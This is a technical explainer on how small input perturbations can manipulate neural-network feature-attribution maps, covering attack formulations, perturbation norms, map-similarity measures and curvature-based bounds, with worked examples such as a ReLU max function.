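# How much input change it takes to manipulate a neural network's feature-attribution explanations

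## What is a feature-attribution explanation, and what does it mean to manipulate one?

A feature-attribution explanation is a set of scores that indicate how much each part of an input mattered to a machine-learning model's prediction. The parts are pixels in an image, words in a sentence, or entries on a loan application. Together, the scores for one prediction form an attribution map, which for images is usually shown as a coloured overlay on the picture. Developers use these maps to check that a neural network relies on the relevant parts of its input. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark rather than by the animal, a flaw that a high accuracy score would not reveal.

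An attribution map is much less useful if someone can manipulate it. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) made changes to photographs that were hard to see and didn't change the network's label, but moved the attribution map to parts of the picture that no person would call relevant. Their motivating example was a doctor who uses the map of a pathology image to decide where to take a biopsy. If the map were manipulated, the doctor could choose the wrong site even though the label, "malignant", was still correct. In *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) trace attacks on explanations back to the 2017 paper and describe such small input changes as the most common attack on explanations of single predictions.

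### From class scores to attribution maps

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of $d$ numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, the red, green and blue values of its pixels. It computes a score for each class, $f_1(x), f_2(x), \dots$, and a final step called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The predicted class $c$ is the one with the highest score. The gradient of $f_c$ with respect to the input has $d$ entries. The $i$-th entry, $\partial f_c / \partial x_i$, is the rate at which the score for class $c$ changes as $x_i$ increases and the other values stay fixed.

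The simplest attribution map is the gradient itself, often with the signs dropped: $h_i(x) = |\partial f_c / \partial x_i|$. Gradient × input multiplies each slope by the value it belongs to, $h_i(x) = x_i \, \partial f_c / \partial x_i$. Both have trouble wherever the score has levelled off, because a feature that contributed a great deal can then have a slope near zero. Integrated gradients deals with this by choosing a baseline $x'$, for instance a black image, and averaging the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

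$$h_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\,dt$$

These scores add up exactly to $f_c(x) - f_c(x')$, the difference that the map is meant to account for.

Changing the baseline can change an explanation substantially. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the toy model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients assigns ½ to each feature. With $(1, 0)$, it assigns 0 to the first and 1 to the second. (Gradient × input assigns 1 to each, totaling twice the output.) The scores change even though the model and input stay the same and there is no attacker, so a test of manipulation has to hold the explanation method's settings fixed.

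Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and passes it back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Each neuron $j$ divides its share $R_j$ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to $j$. This is the basic rule, and it has several variants for different layers. DeepLIFT instead runs the network on both the input $x$ and a reference input $x'$, and distributes the difference $f_c(x) - f_c(x')$ according to how far each neuron's activation differs from its value on the reference.

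Grad-CAM computes its attributions at the last convolutional layer of an image network rather than at the pixels. This layer outputs a stack of small grids $A^k$, whose positions correspond to positions in the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$, adds up the weighted grids, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Since the grids often have only 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 cells, the maps are coarse and smooth.

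SmoothGrad adds random noise $\eta_n$ to each of $N$ copies of the input, uses another method $h$ to compute a map for each noisy copy, and averages the maps, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_n h(x + \eta_n)$. Noppel puts the usual number of copies at about 50.

LIME and SHAP need no gradients at all. LIME cuts the image into patches, greys out random selections of them and records the probability of the predicted class for each altered copy, with about 2,000 copies by default. It then fits a linear model that predicts the probability from which patches remain, and the weights of that linear model are the scores. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. If $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, the score of feature $i$ is

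$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the output when feature $i$ is added, if the features are added one at a time in random order. Computing it exactly takes on the order of $2^d$ evaluations for $d$ features, so software estimates it from a sample.

Some of these methods produce identical or similar maps, even though their descriptions differ. Sarpong and Commey note that in networks without bias terms that use ReLU units (which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise), a standard form of LRP produces the same map as gradient × input. Under narrower conditions, DeepLIFT approximates integrated gradients. When two methods are exactly equivalent, an input change that distorts one map distorts the other to the same degree.

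### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write $h(x)$ for the attribution map at $x$, $\delta$ for the perturbation, which is the change the attacker adds to the input, and ε for the budget, the largest perturbation the attacker may use. Ghorbani and colleagues pose the attack as follows:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(h(x),\, h(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and }\; \arg\max_k f_k(x+\delta) = \arg\max_k f_k(x)$$

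$D$ is some measure of how far apart two maps are, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. The second condition makes this a prediction-preserving attack. Ghorbani and colleagues scale each map so that its scores sum to 1 before comparing maps. Multiplying all the scores by the same factor therefore has no effect, and an attack has to change their relative sizes.

Their search starts from the original image. In each round, it computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase $D$ and moves the value one small step in that direction. It then pulls any value that has moved more than ε from its original value back within that limit. After many rounds, it keeps the image with the largest $D$ among all those produced that still receive the original label.

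Computing the direction requires second derivatives, because a gradient map already consists of first derivatives. In a ReLU network, these second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, during the search, then test the finished image on the original network. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) make the same substitution in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*.

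The method has changed little since. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes an attack that also maximises the difference between maps within a fixed radius. It searches from several starting points, because the problem has many local optima, and adds a penalty that discourages a change of class. If the final perturbation still changes the class, the attack shrinks it until the original label returns.

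All of this measures damage at a fixed budget. To find how much change an attacker needs, we instead fix the damage and look for the smallest $\|\delta\|$ that causes it. The usual experiments give only an upper bound on this size. If an attack succeeds with a budget of 8/255, the smallest sufficient perturbation is no larger than 8/255. A failed attack is only weak evidence that a larger perturbation is needed, since a better search might have succeeded. Establishing a lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation below some size can change the map by more than a stated amount.

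#### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

An untargeted attack only has to make the map differ from the original. Two attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues do this. One lowers the scores of the $k$ features that originally ranked highest, and the other moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible. A targeted attack has to produce a result chosen in advance. Another attack by Ghorbani and colleagues concentrates score in a selected region of the image, while Dombrowski and colleagues prescribe the whole map, for example by making a picture of a dog produce the map that belongs to a picture of a cat. Noppel adds a "semitargeted" type, in which the target depends on each input's own map (its inverse, say), though for a single input this is the same as a targeted attack. A targeted attack also succeeds as an untargeted one if its target differs enough from the original. The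 smallest untargeted perturbation is therefore never larger than the smallest one that reaches such a target, even if particular experiments find otherwise.

Attacks also differ in what they preserve. An unchanged label is a loose requirement. In a two-class problem the probability of the winning class could fall from 99% to 51% and the label would survive, but anyone watching the confidence figure would notice. Dombrowski and colleagues hold the network's entire output roughly constant. With $g(x)$ for the vector of outputs and $h^t$ for the target map, their attack minimises

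$$\|h(x+\delta) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second term. The median change in output was around one thousandth. That is a harder task for the attacker, and for the same change in the map it can only raise the minimum perturbation. This formula contains no budget, however. The authors want a small perturbation and get one, but its size is something they measure afterwards, and it need not be the smallest that would have worked.

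A white-box attacker can use the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker can only query the model repeatedly and observe its outputs and explanations. The same terms also describe explanation methods. LIME is a black-box explanation method because it only queries the model, but a white-box attacker can still attack it. The attacker's access does not change the size of the smallest sufficient perturbation, but it affects how close to that minimum the attacker can get and how many queries the attack needs.

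DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, separates attacks that change the explanation but keep the prediction from attacks that change the prediction but keep the explanation. The second kind is a different problem because the attacker needs the explanation to stay the same. Attackers can also change the model's weights. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned networks to produce wrong explanation maps across a whole validation set, which lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. This kind of attacker must be able to replace the model but doesn't need to change the inputs, whereas an input attacker leaves the model alone and usually computes a new perturbation for each input.

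*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) uses the same definition of an attack (same predicted class, similar input, very different map) but warns that scores based on it may unfairly penalise changes in attribution. The network may rely on different features at $x + \delta$ than at $x$, in which case an accurate map should change. An attack of this kind therefore shows that the map is unstable, but not that it is wrong.

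### Measuring the change to the input

Researchers usually measure the size of a perturbation with one of three norms. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single value, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget may alter the whole image, but only faintly. Ghorbani and colleagues chose this norm because it tightly limits the change to each feature. The ℓ2 size is the Euclidean length of the whole change, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The ℓ0 size is the number of values changed, so an attacker with an ℓ0 budget may alter only a few places, but by as much as the pixel range allows. Some authors count pixels instead, and a colour pixel has three values.

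The norms do not convert into one another. Take a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a standard size for image classifiers, with values scaled to run from 0 to 1. It has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose an attacker changes every one of them by 8/255, which is 8 steps on the usual 256-step scale. The ℓ2 size is then

$$\frac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.0314 \times 388 \approx 12.2$$

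Now suppose the attacker turns only 1% of the pixels, about 502, from black to white. That changes 1,506 values by 1 each, so the ℓ2 size of the change is $\sqrt{1{,}506} \approx 39$.

| Perturbation of a 224 × 224 colour image | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value changed by 8/255 | 0.031 | 12.2 | 150,528 |
| 1% of pixels from black to white | 1 | 38.8 | 1,506 |
| 49 pixels from black to white | 1 | 12.1 | 147 |

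The second perturbation is 32 times as large as the first in ℓ∞ and about three times as large in ℓ2, but a hundred times smaller in ℓ0. The third has practically the same ℓ2 size as the first but looks very different. The first is a faint texture over the whole picture, while the third is a set of scattered white dots. Someone who knows only that an attack had an ℓ2 size of 12.2 can conclude that its ℓ∞ size is between 0.031 and 1, which is almost the whole possible range. Budgets in different norms are not directly comparable, and a ranking of attacks by size may reverse when the norm changes.

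The measured size of a change also depends on the image size and the units. Changing every value of a 32 × 32 colour image, the format of the common test set CIFAR-10, by the same 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of only 1.7, because there are fewer values to add up. Some papers measure pixel values from 0 to 255, some from 0 to 1, and some after a further rescaling inside the network. The radius of 0.1 in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the inputs.

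None of the norms measures how visible a change is. Brightening an entire image by 8/255 has the same ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ0 sizes as raising a random half of the pixels by 8/255 and lowering the other half by the same amount (leaving aside pixels already at the end of the scale). But the uniform change is very hard to spot, while the random one leaves grain on a clear sky. The structural similarity index (SSIM) does distinguish the two. It compares average brightness, contrast and pattern within a small window at each position in both images, then averages the results. Identical images score 1. Dombrowski and colleagues report SSIM along with the mean squared error, which is the ℓ2 size squared and divided by the number of values. The mean squared error is about 0.001 for the first row of the table and 0.01 for the second.

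### Measuring the change to the map

The top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scored features that are still among the top $k$ after the perturbation. It suits users who look only at the brightest part of the overlay. The overlap expected by chance depends on $k$. If the attack randomly shuffled all 50,176 pixel scores of a 224 × 224 image, about 2% of the top 1,000 pixels would remain in the top 1,000.

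Spearman correlation replaces every score in each map with its rank and correlates the two lists of ranks, so 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves. Cosine similarity, $\frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}$, is the cosine of the angle between the two maps $h$ and $h'$, treated as vectors. Pearson correlation equals cosine similarity after subtracting each map's average. If all scores are positive, cosine similarity cannot drop below zero and tends to be high, which can make the maps seem more similar than they are.

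These measures can give such different results that an author could truthfully report the same attack as a total success or a near-total failure. Suppose four features have scores (4, 3, 2, 1), and an attack swaps the first two to give (3, 4, 2, 1). The top-1 overlap is then zero, although the top two features are still the same pair. The Spearman and Pearson correlations are both 0.8, and the cosine similarity is 0.97.

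The centre of mass is the average position in the image, weighted by score. For a map whose scores sum to 1, it is $C(x) = \sum_{i,j} h_{ij}(x)\,(i, j)$. The shift is the distance between the centres before and after. Heo and colleagues divide it by the image's diagonal so that shifts can be compared across images of different sizes. The shift is easy to picture, but it misses some large changes. For example, if one central blob splits into two at opposite edges, the centre of mass stays where it was.

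Researchers also compare maps using SSIM and the mean squared error, but the squared error depends on how the maps are scaled. Dombrowski and colleagues scale each map to sum to 1, so the average pixel score is about 0.00002 and any squared error is tiny. Noppel scales the scores to run from 0 to 1, which makes the errors at least thousands of times larger for maps that look equally different.

According to DFKI, some studies of manipulation report only the distance between explanation maps, while others report a success rate, which requires a threshold for what counts as success. Noppel set the thresholds by asking seven people to sort example maps into those close to the attacker's target and those too far from it. The resulting threshold was a mean squared error of 0.084 for a square target and 0.141 for a target covering the right half of the image. Rank correlations can be roughly judged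 against how much explanation methods differ from one another. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median Spearman correlation between two methods' maps of the same prediction was below 0.5. An attack that lowers the correlation to 0.5 therefore changes the ranking about as much as switching to another explanation method would.

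## Why can an explanation change when the prediction does not?

Consider a model that takes two numbers and outputs the larger one, $g(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$. A neural network with a single ReLU unit computes this function exactly:

$$g(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2)$$

At the input (0.501, 0.500), the output is 0.501 and the gradient is (1, 0), because only the first value affects the output. At (0.500, 0.501), the output is still 0.501, but the gradient is (0, 1), so all of the attribution has moved to the second feature. The perturbation changes each value by 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

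A gradient map depends on the slope of the network's function, which can change sharply while the function's value, the prediction, barely changes. The function $0.001 \sin(1000x)$ never gets further than 0.001 from zero, but its slope goes from 1 to −1 over a distance of about 0.003. Conversely, a tiny perturbation can change the output of a linear model with huge weights greatly, but the gradient is the same everywhere. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) therefore treats the stability of the gradient as a separate problem from the stability of the prediction. A gradient is stable if it stays roughly the same at nearby inputs, whether it is large or small.

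In the max example, the gradient jumps because the ReLU has a kink. Softplus rounds the kink off:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

The larger the sharpness β, the closer softplus is to ReLU. With softplus in place of ReLU, the two entries of the gradient still add up to 1, and feature 1's share is $1/(1 + e^{-\beta(x_1 - x_2)})$. This share is 0.9 when $x_1 - x_2 = 2.2/\beta$ and 0.1 when $x_1 - x_2 = -2.2/\beta$. To move the share from 0.9 to 0.1 without changing the output, an attacker has to lower $x_1$ by about 2.2/β and raise $x_2$ by the same amount. That is 0.022 per feature at β = 100, or between five and six steps of an 8-bit image, and 0.22 at β = 10. At β = 1 it would be 2.2, which is impossible if the inputs have to stay between 0 and 1. With softplus, the function only approximates the maximum, and its output is too high by 0.69/β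 when the two inputs are equal.

### How close the kinks are in a larger network

In the max example the gradient changes only on the line $x_1 = x_2$, where the ReLU switches on or off. Every ReLU in a larger network has a boundary like this, and together the boundaries cut the input space into regions. Within a region the network is a linear function, so its gradient is constant. The ℓ2 distance from an input $x$ to the nearest boundary is

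$$\min_j \frac{|z_j(x)|}{\|\nabla z_j(x)\|_2}$$

where $z_j$ is the value that enters the ReLU of neuron $j$. Lee and colleagues prove that the gradient cannot change within this distance. At (0.501, 0.500), the only neuron has $z = 0.001$ and $\nabla z = (1, -1)$, so the distance is $0.001/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.0007$.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, measured the same distance in fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. At 10,000 random points with the same mean and variance as the images, the average distance stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n throughout training, where n is the number of neurons. For a network with 200 neurons, that is between 0.002 and 0.0075. Points from the training and test sets gave similar results. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018)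 reports that even in a network with one hidden layer, the regions were too small after normal training to give a meaningful guarantee of robustness. Regions may also be denser around real images. According to *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020), a ball around a training example tends to contain more regions than a ball around an arbitrary point, although the boundaries tend to move away from the training examples during training.

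However, crossing one boundary usually changes the gradient very little. In the max example, the gradient depends on a single ReLU, but in a network with a million neurons, each boundary switches only one of them, and the gradient changes only by that neuron's contribution. The distance to the nearest boundary is therefore a lower bound on the input change needed to alter the map, and a visible change usually takes more. How much more depends on how many boundaries the attacker can cross within the budget and whether their effects add up. Curvature is a convenient way to describe this.

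### How fast the map changes, and in which direction

Let $f$ be the score of the predicted class. Ghorbani and colleagues approximate the change in the gradient map by

$$\nabla f(x + \delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta, \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. In a linear model it is zero, so no perturbation can change the map. In a ReLU network it is also zero almost everywhere, so the analysis makes sense only for a smooth version of the network, such as one that uses softplus instead of ReLU.

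Their simplest non-linear case is a single neuron, $f(x) = \psi(w \cdot x)$, where $w$ holds the weights and $\psi$ is a curved function. Relative to its original value, the score of feature $i$ changes by

$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla f)_i} = \frac{w_i\,(w \cdot \delta)\,\psi''(w \cdot x)}{w_i\,\psi'(w \cdot x)} = (w \cdot \delta)\,\frac{\psi''(w \cdot x)}{\psi'(w \cdot x)}$$

An attacker who may change each value by at most ε gets the largest effect from $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which makes $w \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Ghorbani and colleagues assume that the Euclidean length of $w$ stays fixed as the number of features $d$ grows, because training usually penalises large weights. The sum of the absolute weights can still grow. If the length is 1 and all weights have the same size, the sum is $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 55 for a 32 × 32 colour image and 388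 for a 224 × 224 colour image, so the same ε has seven times the effect on the larger image.

This growth comes from the choice of norm. If the budget limits the perturbation's ℓ2 length instead, $w \cdot \delta$ cannot exceed ε times the ℓ2 length of $w$, however many features there are. The larger image is easier to attack because an ℓ∞ budget allows a perturbation with a much greater ℓ2 length.

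The single neuron is also a poor model of manipulation. The right-hand side of the formula does not contain $i$, so every score changes by the same factor, and scaling the map to sum to 1 cancels the change. As Ghorbani and colleagues point out, the perturbation $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ is also the one that changes the prediction most. An attack that preserves the prediction needs at least two neurons that respond to different directions in the input.

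An appendix to their paper analyzes such a network, $f(x) = \sum_j v_j\,\psi(w_j \cdot x)$, assuming that the weight vectors $w_j$ are perpendicular to each other. The gradient is a weighted sum of all the $w_j$, but the map changes fastest along just one of them, $w_k$, where $k$ is the neuron with the largest $|v_k\,\psi''(w_k \cdot x)|\,\|w_k\|^2$. If a hundred neurons contribute equally to the gradient, the angle between the gradient and $w_k$ is about 84°, so an attacker can move along $w_k$ and change the map quickly while barely changing the score. In the softplus version of the max example, the angle at $x_1 = x_2$ is exactly 90°, because the score rises fastest along (1, 1) and the map changes fastest along (1, −1).

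Ghorbani and colleagues measured this angle for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a convolutional network they had retrained with softplus, which reached 73% accuracy. They describe the two directions as generally orthogonal, but the axis of their histogram runs from 30° to 150°. That is far wider than chance would produce, since two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are almost always within about 3° of perpendicular. The direction that most changes the map therefore probably affects the prediction quite a lot for some images.

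Holding the score fixed constrains an attacker little. The attacker can take any perturbation and subtract the part that lies along the score's gradient, which keeps the score constant to first order. This removes only one of 3,072 dimensions. Even if the perturbation was originally at 30° to the gradient, half its length remains. An attacker who only has to preserve the label has even more freedom.

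### The curvature theorem

The inputs with exactly the same score as $x$ form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface at every point. If the surface bends sharply, an attacker can turn the gradient a long way by moving the input a short distance along it, whereas moving along a flat surface doesn't turn the gradient at all. In the max example, the inputs with output 0.501 form a right-angled corner, where the gradient turns by 90°.

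Dombrowski and colleagues turned this picture into a theorem. It concerns the normalised gradient $n(x) = \nabla f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|$, which keeps the direction of the gradient and discards its length. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$ on the same surface,

$$\|n(x') - n(x)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(x, x') \;\le\; \beta\, C\; d_g(x, x')$$

Here $d_g(x, x')$ is the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path from $x$ to $x'$ that stays on the surface. The principal curvatures describe how strongly the surface bends in different directions, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the one with the largest absolute value anywhere on the part of the surface under consideration. The theorem has three conditions:

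- The network uses softplus with sharpness β.
- The part of the surface inside a small ball around $x$ is a single connected piece.
- The length of the gradient on that piece never falls below some positive number $m$.

The constant $C$ depends on the weights and on $m$.

The proof first bounds the Hessian by β times a sum of products of the weights' norms. The curvature of the surface is the second derivative along the surface divided by the length of the gradient, so dividing the Hessian bound by $m$ bounds the curvature. The last step adds up how much the gradient turns along the path from $x$ to $x'$.

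Dombrowski and colleagues read the result as a ceiling on how far a manipulation can change the map. Read backwards, it is a lower limit on how far the attacker must travel. To change the normalised map by $\Delta$, the attacker needs

$$d_g(x, x') \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta}{|\lambda_{\max}|} \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta}{\beta\, C}$$

The first of these limits is within a factor of two of the actual path length in the softplus version of the max example. The curvature peaks at $\beta/\sqrt{2}$, where $x_1 = x_2$. Moving feature 1's share of the gradient from 0.9 to 0.1 changes the normalised gradient by 1.25, so the path must be at least 1.77/β long. Its actual length is about 3.5/β. Halving β doubles both lengths, which is the basis for smoothing as a defence.

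For real networks the backward reading is much weaker, first because of how it measures distance. A budget limits the straight-line size of the perturbation, but $d_g$ is measured along the surface and can be much longer. In the max example the difference is small (3.1/β straight, 3.5/β along the surface), but on a strongly folded surface two inputs can be close together in a straight line and far apart along the surface. Dombrowski and colleagues also conclude that very similar inputs can have drastically different maps. The attacker does not have to follow the surface either, since only the finished image needs to have the right output. If an attack preserves the label but lets the score change, it ends on another surface, where the theorem does not apply.

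The constant $C$ is also extremely loose. It contains a sum of products of the layers' Frobenius norms (a layer's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights), and in the largest products every norm is squared. In a network with 16 layers, each with a norm of 10, one of these products is $10^{32}$, which makes the guaranteed distance practically zero. Ghorbani and colleagues derive a similar product bound in an appendix and call it "suggestive rather than conclusive", since such bounds are rarely tight. For a ReLU network, which corresponds to an infinite β, there is no guarantee. Attacks are still needed to show that ReLU networks are easy to manipulate, because an explanation may change little even when the bound on its change is large or absent.

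The theorem covers only the normalised gradient, not integrated gradients, LRP or Grad-CAM. Dombrowski and colleagues expect similar results for methods that propagate relevance backwards, because those methods behaved similarly in their experiments, but leave the theory to future work. Curvature is still the usual explanation for fragile gradient maps. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) gives the same explanation, but warns that replacing ReLU with a smoother function can make a network perform worse.

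### A limit in ordinary distance

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, use a condition that avoids the geodesic distance. They call an attribution map $h$ locally robust at $x$ if there is a number λ such that

$$\|h(x) - h(x')\|_2 \le \lambda\, \|x - x'\|_2$$

for every $x'$ within a chosen radius of $x$. This is a Lipschitz condition, a limit on how fast a quantity can change. It works for any attribution method, and it holds whether or not $x$ and $x'$ have the same output. Read backwards, it requires a perturbation of ℓ2 size at least $\Delta/\lambda$ to change the map by $\Delta$, provided that the perturbation stays within the radius. In the softplus version of the max example, the gradient map has λ = β/2. Moving feature 1's share from 0.9 to 0.1 changes the unnormalised gradient by 1.13, so the perturbation must have an ℓ2 size of at least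 2.3/β. The true figure is 3.1/β.

With the original ReLU, no single λ works for all inputs, because λ grows without bound as the input gets closer to the kink. At (0.501, 0.500), the gradient can jump by $\sqrt{2}$ over a distance of 0.0007, so λ is 2,000. At (0.5001, 0.5000), it is 20,000.

λ is hard to find for a real network. In the first theorem of *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, Wang and colleagues bound it using $L$, the largest rate at which the score can change near $x$, and conclude that λ is proportional to $L$. The max function is a counterexample if "proportional" means that a small $L$ guarantees a small λ. Its score never changes faster than the input, so $L = 1$ everywhere, but λ has no upper limit. The proof in the supplement gives $\lambda \le 2L/\|x - x^*\|$, where $x^*$ is the nearby input with the worst ratio of map change to distance. If $x^*$ is very close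 to $x$, this bound is very large. The proof also relies on a lemma for functions with a continuous gradient, which ReLU networks lack. The conclusion can fail for smooth functions too, since $0.001\sin(1000x)$ is smooth and has $L = 1$ but a λ of up to 1,000.

Another of their theorems connects λ to the Hessian. To first order, a perturbation of ℓ2 size $r$ changes the gradient by at most $r$ times the largest absolute eigenvalue of $H$ at $x$. This is Ghorbani and colleagues' approximation with the worst possible δ. The bound is not guaranteed, because the Hessian may be small at $x$ but large a short distance away. A guaranteed lower limit on the input change requires the largest absolute eigenvalue over the whole ball.

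### Can the map change by an arbitrarily large amount?

Sarpong and Commey summarise the attacks more strongly, writing that for gradient-based maps on ReLU networks, a small perturbation that nearly preserves the prediction can change the map by at least $C$, where $C$ "can be made arbitrarily large". They credit the constructions to Ghorbani et al. and Dombrowski et al. and give no proof themselves.

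This is false for a fixed network, because the change in its gradient map is bounded. Each of the network's $N$ neurons is either on or off, so there are at most $2^N$ combinations, and each combination makes the network a single linear function with a single gradient. The number of linear regions is therefore finite, as Hanin and Rolnick note, and no perturbation can change the gradient map by more than the largest difference between any two of the gradients. That difference is $\sqrt{2}$ in the max example, and at most 2 for normalised gradients in any network. Changes in gradient × input and Grad-CAM are also bounded when the pixel values have a fixed range. Sarpong and Commey themselves describe ReLU attributions as piecewise constant in the same passage.

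Someone who is free to choose the network can make the jump in the map as large as they like, for instance by using $1000 \max(x_1, x_2)$, although this also multiplies the output by 1,000. In a fixed network, the ratio of map change to perturbation size can be arbitrarily large because some inputs lie so close to a boundary that an arbitrarily small perturbation can carry them across it. For any given input that is not on a boundary, the perturbation cannot be smaller than the distance to the nearest one.

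The finite number of gradients does not prevent manipulation in practice. A network with 200 neurons could have up to $2^{200}$, or about $10^{60}$, regions. Real networks have far fewer, and Hanin and Rolnick found that a line through the origin and a training image crosses roughly as many regions as the network has neurons. But an attacker can choose among a vast number of lines. The gradient map cannot match every target exactly, but the attacks of Dombrowski and colleagues did not need an exact match.

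### Is the method at fault, or the network?

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the change in explanation to the network. In the version of their paper published by the AAAI conference, they argue that a gradient map measures how sensitive the network is to infinitesimal changes at one input, and that after the perturbation it measures this at a different input. Both maps are correct, and the method is "doing what it is supposed to do". The maps differ because the network's sensitivity differs between two nearly identical inputs.

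The max example supports them. At (0.501, 0.500) the first value sets the output, and at (0.500, 0.501) the second one does. A map that follows this switch is accurate. But other methods give very different accounts of the same function and the same perturbation:

| Map for max(x₁, x₂) | At (0.501, 0.500) | At (0.500, 0.501) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (0.501, 0) | (0, 0.501) |
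| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | (0.251, 0.250) | (0.250, 0.251) |
| Gradient of the softplus version, β = 10 | (0.5025, 0.4975) | (0.4975, 0.5025) |

Integrated gradients flips completely, because the straight line from the baseline stays on one side of the kink all the way to the input. Wang and colleagues describe the same problem for two inputs on opposite sides of a ridge. The Shapley values hardly move, since either feature alone would produce almost the full output. (The top-1 overlap is zero in every row, because the two features always swap places. The cosine similarity is 0 in the first two rows and above 0.9999 in the others.)

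The network alone cannot fully account for why an explanation changes when the prediction does not. Dombrowski and colleagues also recovered the original maps of manipulated images by smoothing only the explanation, without changing the model. A doctor who uses a map to choose a biopsy site wants to know which part of the image supports the diagnosis, and measuring how the output responds to infinitesimal changes in the input may not show this.

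Stability alone is a poor reason to prefer a method, though. A map that gave every feature the same score would be impossible to manipulate and would explain nothing. The softplus row comes close to this, since its scores are stable because they barely depend on which of the two inputs is larger. Ghorbani and colleagues are right that the gradient is accurate at both inputs, but the λ that determines how much change an attacker needs depends on both the network and the explanation method. A measured perturbation size therefore means little unless both are specified.

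## How much change do gradient-based attacks need?

Changing each colour value in an ImageNet photograph by at most 8 steps on the 0–255 scale can push most of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels out of the top 1,000 without changing the label. Ghorbani and colleagues showed this with a white-box attack, but they also found that random noise of the same size displaces most of those pixels. How much more damage the attack does than noise depends on the measure of damage, the network and the explanation method.

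### How the attack searches

Ghorbani and colleagues wrote three versions of their iterative attack, which differ only in the dissimilarity measure $D$ that each round is meant to increase. Here $x$ is the original image, $\tilde x = x + \delta$ is the current one, and each map is scaled to sum to 1.

- Top-k: $D = -\sum_{i \in B} h_i(\tilde x)$, where $B$ contains the $k$ features with the highest original scores.
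- Mass-centre: $D = \|C(\tilde x) - C(x)\|_2$, the distance between the old and new centres of mass.
- Region-targeted: $D = \sum_{i \in A} h_i(\tilde x)$, where $A$ is a region that the attacker chose in advance.

The top-k version lowers the total score of the original top pixels, because the top-k overlap itself is a count and has no useful gradient. Since the scores sum to 1, any score these pixels lose must move to other pixels, possibly adjacent ones. The mass-centre version has to move score across the image, and the region-targeted version also controls where it ends up. In one example, the attackers targeted the cloud above a trailer truck, and a budget of 8 moved the map's focus to the cloud for all three explanation methods they tested. They give no averages for the region-targeted version, because it needs a suitable region for each image.

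The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero almost everywhere, so a gradient-based attack run directly on one would find no direction that increases $D$. The attack would leave the original image unchanged, even if a kink only 0.001 away would drastically change the map.

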